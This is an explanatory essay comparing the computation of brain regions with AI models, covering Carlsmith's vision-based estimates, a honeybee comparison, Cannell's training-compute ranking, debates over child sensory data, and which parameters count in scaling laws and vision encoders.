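The share of the brain used in the estimate should cover only the tissue that does the same job as the model, and CoAtNet-7's job is narrow. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes models developed on image classification alone and leaves locating objects and tracing their outlines for future work. Dividing by 30% would be reasonable only if the model could do everything the visual cortex does, including judging depth, following movement and guiding the hands.

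V1 isn't a good match for CoAtNet-7 either. The author chose it to be conservative and to exclude cognitive processes that image models clearly don't cover. But V1 mostly handles simple features such as edges, while recognising an object also depends on later visual areas. V1 and CoAtNet-7 therefore each do some work that the other doesn't. These differences bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

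In principle, Carlsmith's approach is the best of the three, because it is based on the fraction of the visual areas' total capacity used to label images. Nobody has measured that fraction. The share of V1 activity that an image model can predict is one possible guide, and Carlsmith used recordings from monkeys to estimate that this share is at least 7%. Using 7% of V1's share of neurons would raise the CoAtNet-7 estimate to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but a model that predicts 7% of V1's activity doesn't necessarily perform 7% of its computation.

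The choice of machine matters about as much as the choice of share. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2, although both models label photographs about as well as people by some standard. If we paired EfficientNet-B2 with V1's 0.3% share of the brain, the whole-brain estimate would be only about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Human-level labelling has no single computing requirement, because small gains in accuracy can require much more computation.

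### Labelling is a small part of vision

The forum post lists several things that the visual system does and CoAtNet-7 doesn't, such as building a stable picture from many quick eye movements, representing a scene in three dimensions and working out what is happening over time. After collecting most of the figures, its author concluded that the initial assumption that a machine already covered one brain region was wrong.

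The objection about resolution, also on the list, is weaker than it looks. The eye has 120 million rods (cells that detect dim light) and the model's images have only about a quarter of a million pixels, but the retina condenses its input, so V1 receives signals from only about a million fibres. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 790,000 numbers, which is nearly as many.

V1 also seems to perform tasks that have little to do with the image in front of the eyes. Carlsmith cites mouse studies in which V1 activity changed with the mouse's movements and with where the mouse seemed to think it was in a virtual maze. In a study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in activity for only about half of them.

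A more demanding task would take the machine more computation. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and locates several objects in a picture, needs about 300 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2. The whole-brain estimate need not rise by as much, because a machine that does more of the brain's work should be compared with a larger share of the brain's capacity. If the harder task used 300 times as much of that capacity, the estimate wouldn't change.

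Brains also learn while they work, whereas an image model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. The forum post estimates the computing power for learning separately, by spreading the 2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train CoAtNet-7 over 18 years of life and scaling up from V1. The author gives the result as 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but the post's inputs come to about 1.1 × 10¹⁷, and by either figure learning would take more computing power than seeing.

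### If vision were half the brain

Some people object that if vision takes up half the brain, a machine that has solved vision should need only about twice the computing power to match the whole brain. Image models became very good without bringing general AI nearly that close.

If the visual system's share is one half, an estimate based on CoAtNet-7 is that a brain needs about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A V100, a computer chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could perform about twice that many, yet nobody in 2021 could run a general AI on one.

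This is a good argument against dividing an image labeller's computing power by one half, but a much weaker one against the method as a whole. One half is close to the visual share of a macaque's cortex, and the human share is smaller. More importantly, labelling photographs is only part of vision. If it accounts for 0.01% of the brain's computing power, it isn't puzzling that good image models arrived long before general AI.

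Carlsmith's estimates also assume that the computer is running the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. So even if the share were one half, engineers could have had enough hardware for general AI without knowing how to build it.

### Is visual tissue typical?

Moravec thought the retina might do more computing for its size than most of the brain, because good vision is important to survival. If so, scaling up from the retina gives too high an estimate. But the retina seems to learn less than the cortex, and it has fewer connections and feedback loops. If learning, connections and feedback loops take a lot of computation to reproduce, the estimate is too low. Several retina researchers Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, so its differences from the rest of the brain may not rule out the method.

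V1 has an advantage over the retina because it is part of the cortex, but its neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than is typical there.

The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in about 10% of its volume, which is why V1's share of the brain is smaller by neurons than by volume. Scaling by neuron count therefore assigns about 7 × 10¹⁵ of the 8.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the V1 estimate to the cerebellum, which uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. Counting only the 16.3 billion neurons of the cortex would reduce the estimate to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. As with elephants, whether to count the cerebellum can matter more than exactly where the visual system's boundary is drawn.

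### Different methods and compact models

A machine may do the same job as the brain in a completely different way, but the computing power it uses would still show how much is enough for that job, though not the minimum needed. In a shorter summary of the report, Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith compares this to studying an old bridge before building a new one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

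Scaling up to the rest of the brain is a bigger problem. A computer can multiply two large numbers with a single FLOP. Suppose a person takes 100 seconds to do it and uses a tenth of their brain. The method would then put the whole brain at 0.1 FLOP/s, which is absurdly low. Carlsmith argues that recognising objects is a fairer test, because brains evolved to do that but not to multiply large numbers. This is reasonable, but computers could still be labelling images by a method that needs unusually little computation.

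The early layers of image models detect edges, as the primary visual cortex (V1) does, and researchers can use the models' internal activity to predict how neurons will respond to a picture. But good predictions don't prove that a model processes images the way the cortex does. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that two models could make identical predictions for every image and still encode the information in different forms. When predicting V1 responses, a network with random weights came closer to a trained one only when the researchers could combine hundreds of its units to predict each neuron.

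Recent work also suggests that large networks are an inefficient way to model visual neurons. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 29,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the mice saw up to 65,000 natural images. A network with only two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, predicted over 70% of the variation in the neurons' responses. The second layer could be small if each neuron was modeled separately, in a "minimodel", and similar simplifications worked for monkey V1.

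In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) went further with V4, a later visual area in macaques. They built a model with 60 million parameters, choosing new images to show the monkeys as the model improved. They then compressed it into models with similar accuracy but 5,000 times fewer parameters, about 12,000 each. They could also greatly compress models of V1 and of the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise whole objects. One compact V4 model was simple enough for them to work out how it detects dots.

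These results make the high estimates based on retina networks less convincing, since those networks may also be much larger than necessary. But each compact model covers only one neuron. If 100 million neurons each needed a separate model with 12,000 parameters, the total would be 1.2 trillion parameters, compared with 2.5 billion in CoAtNet-7. The true total would probably be much lower, because the compact models share similar early filters and could use a common first stage, but nobody has yet shown how much the models could share across an entire visual area. The compact models also predict only how neurons respond to images, so they leave out the learning and the effects of movement that make V1 hard to match.

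### Honeybees and image models

Honeybees offer a way to check the method, because a whole bee brain is small enough to compare with a modest image model. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* reports a comparison guicost made as an intern at Open Philanthropy, using a 2004 experiment. Bees saw a sample picture in a maze, then had to choose the picture of the same kind from four options, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, versus 25% for random guessing.

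guicost compared the bees with a 2019 model that learns new categories of small images from one example of each. The model was right 72.8% of the time with five options. guicost estimates that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options, but the bees' pictures were probably harder to tell apart.

The model used about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per image. Using Carlsmith's synapse-counting method, guicost estimated that a bee brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses performs 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. About a third of that takes place in the mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. Assuming that a bee takes five seconds to choose, its mushroom bodies use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per decision, or 1,000 times as much as the model uses per image.

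The functional method's estimate for the bee brain is roughly 1,000 times lower than the synapse-counting estimate, although the two should roughly agree if the functional method is reliable. The model would need only 4 × 10⁶ FLOP/s to label an image every five seconds, and dividing by a share of one third gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. guicost still saw this result as mild support for comparing brains with machines, because Carlsmith's own estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction.

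The comparison is unfair to the bees in several ways. Researchers built the model for this one task, whereas bees also have to fly, navigate and find food. The bees had practised matching only identical pictures, yet they matched pictures by category. One commenter guessed that a fairer comparison, applied to people and more general AI, would reduce the machine's advantage from 1,000 times to about 20 times. The five-second decision time is also a guess, and a bee that decided in half a second would use a tenth as much computation.

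The comparison also leaves out most of the bee's visual system. guicost counted the mushroom bodies but not the optic lobes, which process input from the eyes and contain more than half of a worker's neurons. The image model starts from raw pixels, so a matched comparison should include the optic lobes. Adding them would raise the share of the brain counted from about a third to about 86%, and the machine's advantage from 1,000 times to about 2,800 times.

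## Language models compared with the whole brain or with its language areas

Anyone comparing a text-only language model with the human brain has to choose between the whole brain and its language areas. Those areas make up very roughly a tenth of the brain, so the choice changes the result about tenfold. Jacob Cannell made both comparisons in a 2022 forum post that ranked brains and AI systems by how much computation each had used to learn.

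### Cannell's ranking

Cannell's measure multiplies two quantities:

$$P = C \times T$$

*C* is the computation in one step and *T* is the number of steps during learning. For animal brains, Cannell counted one operation per synapse per step, and 100 steps a second until the animal matures. A honeybee has about a billion synapses and matures in about a million seconds, so its total is 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶, or 10¹⁷ operations. For humans, he counted 30 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds. A human brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so it would perform roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10²⁵ in total.

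For an AI model, a step is one pass through a training example. VPT, a model that learned to play Minecraft largely from videos of people playing, processed about 1.5 × 10¹¹ frames at 3 × 10¹¹ operations each, or about 5 × 10²² operations in total.

| System | Operations used in learning |
|---|---|
| Honeybee brain | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (labels photographs) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| CLIP (matches images with text) | 10²¹ |
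| Owl monkey visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT (plays Minecraft) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (text) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human language cortex | 10²⁴ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |

Cannell listed brain regions alongside whole brains because most AI systems of the time were specialists. GPT-3 and a raven have almost no tasks in common, so saying which is more capable means little. CLIP and a monkey's visual cortex are easier to compare because both interpret images. Cannell judged CLIP to be between an owl monkey's visual cortex and a human's.

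Even the match between CLIP and the monkey's visual cortex is approximate. Cannell estimated that classifying images takes only about 10% of the neurons used for vision. On that estimate, the part of that cortex that classifies images used about 10²⁰ operations, a tenth of CLIP's total.

Cannell argued that *P* explains the order of capability better than any other simple measure he knew of. But he chose the 17 systems himself and ranked many of them by his own judgement. He also treated *P* as a limit on capability and not a guarantee of it, and he expected that general AI might need new algorithms as well as more computation. He used this model to estimate a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032.

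### What a tenfold difference means in years

Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations. Developers needed about three times as much computation to reach Cannell's figure for human language cortex, and about 33 times as much to reach his figure for the whole brain.

Growth in training has been fast enough to make this difference fairly small in time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks AI development, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes

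$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 5} \approx 1.4\ \text{years}$$

or about 17 months. Starting from GPT-3, the trend reaches the language figure after 9 months and the whole-brain figure after 26.

The tenfold increase every 17 months applies to the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training computation. Training computation for these models was therefore growing much more slowly.

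### Models from 2023 to 2026

The largest models are now trained with far more compute than either of Cannell's figures. Epoch AI's 2025 list of the largest training runs puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4 had passed the whole-brain figure by its release in March 2023, about six months after Cannell's post.

| Model | Training operations | Multiple of language cortex | Multiple of whole brain |
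|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 | 15 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50 |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | about 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 100 |

The recent figures are rough because companies rarely publish them. Grok 4, from xAI, is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known. Epoch estimated the resources behind it from details about the previous model, Grok-3, and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch labels the Opus 4 figure speculative. The Mythos figure is a guess that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes his guess and finds it consistent with Epoch's longer trend.

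In 2022, the best text models looked close to human scale when compared with the language areas, but far from it when compared with the whole brain. The largest models now exceed both, so the choice affects only how far ahead they are. Each model in the last three rows would still be above the whole-brain figure if its estimate were off by a factor of ten.

Being ahead on this measure doesn't make a model more intelligent than a person. GPT-4 had twice the whole-brain figure and still made mistakes that few adults would make. Training computation also tracks capability only loosely across models. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less computation. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods for training models to reason. It estimates that these methods can cut the computation needed in the first and largest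 stage of training about tenfold for the same performance, which is about the same factor that separates Cannell's two figures.

### How to count a brain's operations

The tenfold difference is also small compared with the uncertainty about what counts as an operation in a brain. Cannell's 10²⁵ assumes that every synapse is active 100 times a second. He estimates that neurons fire only about once a second on average, so most synapses are idle at any moment. He used the higher rate because the chips that run AI models work most efficiently when they multiply whole grids of numbers, including the zeros, so a chip that copied the brain synapse by synapse would have to process the idle synapses too.

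If we count only the signals that actually arrive, the whole brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and 10²³ in 30 years. GPT-3's total is then three times the brain's, rather than 3% of it. Cannell himself used this kind of count in 2023, when he estimated that the language areas perform perhaps 10²² operations, a thirtieth of GPT-3's total.

He was replying to a post by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes asked how much computing power it would take to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes started from Carlsmith's synapse-counting method, took figures towards the low end, and settled on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. One high-end gaming graphics card could do about that much in 2023.

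Byrnes objects to copying the brain synapse by synapse. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying the same numbers. In his view, programmers who understood the brain's learning methods could likewise implement them directly and skip most of the biological detail.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, thinks Byrnes's count for learning is about 1,000 times too low. Synapses change strength through complicated chemical processes, and Dalrymple estimates that each synapse needs the equivalent of about 1,000 FLOP a second, while Byrnes allows about one. Both use 10¹⁴ synapses and 3 × 10⁸ seconds (roughly ten years).

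The table puts the four estimates side by side and gives the language areas a tenth of each.

| Basis for the estimate | Whole brain | GPT-3 ÷ language areas | GPT-3 ÷ whole brain | Grok 4 ÷ whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 1 FLOP per synapse per second | 3 × 10²² | 100 | 10 | 17,000 |
| Cannell, signals that arrive | 10²³ | 30 | 3 | 5,000 |
| Cannell's 2022 ranking | 10²⁵ | 0.3 | 0.03 | 50 |
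| Dalrymple, 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second | 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 17 |

Estimates for the whole brain differ by a factor of 1,000, so for GPT-3 the counting method matters far more than which part of the brain is counted. Grok 4 is ahead of the whole brain in every row.

### The case for matching

Most of the brain does jobs that GPT-3 doesn't attempt, such as seeing, walking and regulating body temperature, so comparing GPT-3's training with the whole brain's makes it look further behind at language than it is. Cannell argued that scaling up GPT-3 alone is like scaling up the language cortex alone, and that neither would produce general intelligence.

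Cannell also cited brain-imaging studies in which language models predicted activity in people's language areas, in some cases about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. Deeper layers of a model corresponded to later stages of processing in the brain. He concluded that the models and the language areas compute mostly the same thing, because both learn by predicting words and the task determines the solution.

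Byrnes was not convinced. He imagined that the visual cortex was convolutional and that the scientists studying it knew only a simpler kind of network. When they compared it with their own networks, they would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the brain used their design. This is a good objection to the claim that models and brains work in the same way. It is a weaker objection to matching, which requires only that the two do the same job.

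### Where the match breaks down

It is much harder to say which parts of the brain do what a language model does. Byrnes also guessed about 10% of the cortex, but he counted every area that stores the kind of information found in a language model. These areas included parts of the temporal lobe, the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They extend well beyond the areas that handle words and grammar.

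Recent neuroscience suggests that the brain's language areas do little reasoning. In 2025 Hope Kean, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues scanned people solving logic problems and found that the language areas were not engaged. They also tested people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, who could still do the logic tasks. The patients' results are stronger evidence than the scans, because a scan can miss weak activity, but someone who reasons well without working language areas evidently doesn't need them for that task.

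Understanding a text also takes more than the language areas, according to *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) by Casto, Ivanova, Fedorenko and Kanwisher. They propose that these areas extract a fairly shallow meaning and pass it to other brain areas, which people use to picture the scene, work out what the people in it are thinking and connect it with memories. Someone who reads that a glass fell off a table probably uses knowledge gained from seeing and handling glasses. The paper is partly a call for experiments to test this hypothesis.

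These findings make it easier to separate the language areas from the rest of the brain, but harder to justify comparing a current model with those areas alone. A model that solves logic problems is doing something that people do with other parts of the brain. Cannell could reasonably leave those parts out in 2022, because he thought language models still lacked long-term memory, coherence and general reasoning, which he linked to the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. His comparison therefore suited GPT-3 much better than it suits later models.

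Current models write software, carry out long tasks and often accept images and sound, so the matching rule requires adding the tissue people use for planning, memory, vision and hearing. The tissue left out mostly handles touch, movement and the regulation of the body, so the matched share is much closer to the whole brain than to a tenth of it. For Grok 4, the ratio is 500 if the share is a tenth of the brain and falls to 50 if it is the whole brain.

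### Efficiency and storage

Counting the rest of the brain makes a text model look less advanced in its training but more efficient in its thinking. Byrnes compared the work GPT-3 does in one forward and one backward pass, about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, with the work a person does in thinking a thought. He assumed that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of a cortex running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which comes to 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times GPT-3's figure. Counting the whole cortex would have raised the ratio to 100.

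Cannell thought GPT-3 needed closer to 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP and that the language areas might use from 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², which makes the two about equal. He thought the brain's real advantage was that it learns language from far fewer words. In his view, the brain resembles a very large model, larger than GPT-3 and trained on far less text.

Byrnes also used the language areas to estimate how much information an adult brain stores:

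1. GPT-3 takes up 700 gigabytes, which he thought engineers could compress to about 100.
2. He guessed that it holds 100 times as much as any person knows about the same things, such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects. A person's share would then be about 1 gigabyte.
3. If that takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

This calculation applies Moravec and Carlsmith's method for vision to memory, and its result also depends on the assumed share of the cortex. If language-model knowledge took up only 1% of the cortex, the estimate would be 100 gigabytes. One commenter objected that the calculation assumes what it sets out to show, that a language model already holds everything human language ability requires. Another pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books. At a megabyte each, they would take up about 9 of Byrnes's 10 gigabytes.

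Ten gigabytes spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes thinks the visual cortex is part of the reason this figure is so low. A convolutional network learns to detect edges once and uses the same filter across the whole picture. The visual cortex can't share connections like that, so each small patch has to learn edge detection separately, and a great many synapses end up storing nearly the same thing.

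That is a reason to discount visual tissue whether or not vision is part of cognition. A commenter pointed out, though, that the copies aren't wasted, because a system that processes every part of an image at once needs a working copy for each part. The visual cortex therefore counts for a lot if capacity means computation, but much less if it means stored information.

### How much data a child sees

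The same choice has a far larger effect on comparisons of training data. Cannell estimated that by age 30 a person takes in about 10¹⁶ bits through the senses and about 6 × 10¹⁰ bits of language, including inner speech. GPT-3 trained on about 5 × 10¹² bits of text, which is about 80 times a person's language data but about a two-thousandth of their total data. Cannell regarded the language figure as a minimum because the language areas also receive signals from the rest of the brain. He put the maximum at 10¹⁵ bits.

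Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the case for counting sensory data in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and LeCun allowed 10 bytes a second per fibre:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

LeCun compared a child with a large language model trained on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at 2 bytes each. He concluded that the child had seen about 50 times as much data, and that AI could not reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

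The factor of 50 depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. In later talks LeCun assumed only 1 byte a second per fibre for the child, and 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each for the model. The child then receives about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the model 9 × 10¹³, which reduces the factor to about 1.3. Cannell's rate for the optic nerves, 10 million bits a second, is lower still and would put the child slightly behind the model.

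Critics also replied that video is highly redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives more than 100 million bytes at LeCun's lower rate, and nearly all of them repeat what came before. The retina removes some of this repetition, and Cannell estimates that it compresses images by a factor of 100 to 1,000 before they reach the optic nerve. But the signal in the nerve is still largely predictable from one second to the next. Text is a summary of what many people have seen and worked out, so a byte of text may teach a model much more than a byte of video.

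LeCun answered that learning depends on redundancy. A system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs those parts to be predictable from the rest, so it could learn nothing from random noise. He is right that redundant data is useful, but that doesn't show that a system learns as much from a byte of video as from a byte of text. If 98% of the visual data added nothing new, the original factor of 50 would disappear.

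People born blind are a more direct problem for the argument. They receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they learn to speak and reason, and blind and sighted children had similar average scores on the tests of working memory and verbal comprehension described earlier. So the bytes from the optic nerve can't be necessary for general intelligence, and this is good evidence against using them to measure what a mind needs. But blind children still hear, touch and move around, and they can test what happens when they push or drop something, so their abilities are much weaker evidence that a mind could learn the same things from text alone.

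## Which parameters count in the scaling laws of AI models

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little data or a smaller model on a lot of it. Scaling laws help with this choice by providing formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers get the formulas by training many models, most of them fairly small, and fitting curves to the results.

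For any amount of computation, one model size gives the lowest loss. This compute-optimal size roughly follows

$$N \propto C^{a}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *C* is the training computation in FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so *C* is about 6*ND* for *D* tokens. The best amount of data therefore grows as *C* to the power 1 − *a*.

Two influential studies disagreed about *a*, which Kaplan and colleagues (2020) put at 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) put at 0.50. If a developer gets 100 times as much computation, the first figure means training a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much data, while the second means 10 times as much of each. Developers followed the higher figure at first, and Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, think this wasted a vast amount of computation.

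Pearce and Song trace much of the disagreement to which parameters each team counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which turn words and word pieces into vectors (lists of numbers) that the rest of the model uses. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every parameter.

### Embeddings in small and large models

Embeddings are an input interface, not perception in the ordinary sense. Text reaches the model already divided into known symbols, and the model only has to look up each symbol's vector in a table. But the dispute shows that an exponent can change when researchers leave out a component whose share of the total changes with size.

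The embedding table has one vector per vocabulary item, so it grows in proportion to the length of the vectors. The rest of the model grows roughly with the cube of that length, because models with longer vectors usually have more layers too. Embeddings therefore grow only as the cube root of everything else. Pearce and Song fitted this relationship to the models Hoffmann and colleagues had used:

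$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{rest}} + 47{,}491\,N_{\text{rest}}^{1/3}$$

The table applies the formula to four model sizes.

| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings | Total | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 20.2 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 1.05 billion | 4.5% |
| 100 billion | 220 million | 100.2 billion | 0.2% |

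As models grow from 1 million to 1 billion non-embedding parameters, a 1,000-fold increase, their total parameter count grows only about 180-fold. Ignoring embeddings therefore makes small models appear to grow much faster than they do.

Some recent models have even larger embedding shares than the formula predicts. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has extra embedding tables for its individual layers. Embeddings make up about 54% of its 5.1 billion parameters, compared with 4.5% in the 31B model. Google describes E2B as having 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out the extra tables.

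### How the choice changed the exponent

Pearce and Song tested their explanation without repeating either study:

1. They used the formula above to convert between the two ways of counting.
2. They took the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, which adds a term that shrinks with model size and a term that shrinks with data to a minimum loss that no model can avoid. They rewrote it using only non-embedding parameters and the computation those parameters perform.
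3. They worked out the best model size for each amount of computation. The answer was no longer a power law, because the exponent itself changed with size. With one published set of constants, it is about 0.76 for the tiniest models, rises almost to 1 at around 2 million non-embedding parameters, and settles at about 0.51 for large models.
4. They simulated 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, roughly the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and fitted a single power law to the results.

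The fitted exponent was 0.78 with those constants and 0.74 with the ones Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. Both are close to Kaplan's 0.73, although the simulation started from a law with an exponent of about 0.5.

(The direction may look surprising, since leaving out a component with a shrinking share lowered the exponent in the earlier discussion of performance. There, size was used to predict something else. Here, size is what the law predicts.)

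Pearce and Song also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Changing the training schedule changed the exponent less.

Counting accounts for roughly half of the gap between the exponents of 0.88 and 0.50, and a warm-up period that was too long for small models accounts for about a quarter. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) closely reproduced the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting their figures. Counting the last layer, which turns vectors back into words and is as large as the embedding table, reduced the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up reduced it further, to 0.60.

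Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. Their best reason is the practical one that total counts gave nearly the right exponent even for models with under 5 million parameters. They also argue that embeddings capture some of the meaning of words, and so do more than translate. That is a reason not to ignore embeddings, but it doesn't show that an embedding parameter contributes as much as any other.

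### How much of a model is its vision encoder?

Models that take images have a vision encoder, which is much closer to perception. The table compares the encoders of four open models, using the model card for *Kimi K3*, the Gemma report, the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) and the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026). The last column counts only the parameters a model uses on one piece of input, plus the encoder.

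| Model | Vision encoder (billions) | Total (billions) | Share of total | Share of active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.40 | 2,800 | 0.014% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.55 | 31.3 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Kimi-VL | 0.40 | 16.4 | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| MOSS-VL | 0.8 | 11.3 | 7% | 7% |

These shares are far below the 20% to 30% of the human cortex devoted to vision. They vary mostly because the language models differ in size, rather than the encoders. *GroundAnything* (2026) describes a model with the same type of encoder as Kimi K3, also with 401 million parameters, but the whole model has only 4.8 billion parameters, so the encoder's share is 8%.

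The encoder's share of parameters tends to shrink as models grow, as the embedding share does, but it is usually too small to affect a scaling exponent as much. From Kimi-VL to Kimi K3, total parameters grow about 171-fold with the encoder counted and 175-fold without it. Active parameters grow about 33-fold with the encoder and 37-fold without it. Leaving out the encoder would change an exponent based on active parameters by about 4%, and one based on total parameters by less than 1%. The omission could matter more in a study of small models, where an encoder of 0.4 billion parameters might be a fifth of the total.

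The visual share also depends on where we take vision to end. MOSS-VL has another 2.3 billion parameters in layers that let the language model use information from the image. Counting them as visual would raise the share from 7% to 27%. The part counted in the 7% has a clearer boundary than these layers but is smaller, just as V1 has a clearer boundary than the later visual areas of the cortex but is smaller.

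### Parameters, computation and training

An encoder's share of the parameters can be very different from its share of the computation. In *GroundAnything*, the encoder splits an image into as many as 4,096 patches, processes them all, and then merges them in groups of four, so the language model receives at most 1,024 visual tokens. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each patch or token. An image of the maximum size therefore takes 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP in the encoder and about 9 × 10¹² in the rest of the model, which means the encoder has 8% of the parameters but does more than a quarter of the computation.

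If Kimi K3 merges patches in the same way, its encoder does about 1.5% of the computation on an image, which is roughly 100 times its share of the total parameters.

The encoder's share of training computation can differ from its share of parameters, because developers often train the encoder separately on far more images than the combined model will see. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, give the example of SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder trained on 40 billion pairs of images and text, which they estimate at about 10 trillion image tokens. Training an encoder with 400 million parameters on that many tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as the largest budget in the paper's main experiments (2.9 × 10²²).

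A study that counts only the final stage of training treats this as free. Brown and colleagues instead compare models by "lifetime compute", which adds up the computation for every stage, including any separate training of the encoder:

$$C_{\text{lifetime}} = \sum_{s} C_s$$

On this measure, separate training brought no clear benefit. Models with 7% or 15% of their training budget devoted to it did about as well as models whose encoder and language model were trained together from the start, and models with 60% did clearly worse.

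### Models with and without a separate encoder

If one network can learn to see and read equally well, a separate visual part may be unnecessary. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* by training 457 models from scratch on images and text together. Some had a separate vision encoder, while others passed image patches into the main network through a single simple layer.

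Loss fell at almost exactly the same rate in both designs as computation (*C*) increased, in proportion to *C* to the power −0.049. Ten times the computation reduced loss by about 11%. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, and also trained faster and used less memory. Shukor and colleagues concluded that a separate encoder has no inherent advantage.

In the paper, *N* covered only the main network, while *C* included the encoder's computation. For models without an encoder, the best size grew as *C* to the power 0.526. For models with one, its table gives 0.636, but this looks like an error, since both the fitted loss formula and the reported ratio of size to data imply about 0.54. The exponents are uncertain by about 0.09, so there's no sign that the two designs need to grow at different rates.

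Brown and colleagues dispute the conclusion about encoders. They started with a main network of 1.7 billion parameters and added 0.4 billion more, either as an encoder or as extra capacity that images and text shared. All the models used the same amount of computation.

| Design | Visual questions (%) | Text questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 39.0 | 50.7 |
| Encoder added | 44.4 | 49.7 |
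| Main network widened | 38.6 | 51.3 |

The extra parameters helped with visual questions only when they were reserved for vision. Across model sizes, models without an encoder needed about three times as much computation to match models with an encoder on these questions.

Brown and colleagues suggest two reasons why the earlier study missed this. Its encoder may have learned too slowly because of a poorly chosen training setting, and the study averaged the loss on text with the loss on image captions, which can hide a difference in vision. The second reason is convincing because Brown and colleagues' own models also looked similar on the averaged loss but differed clearly on captions and visual questions.

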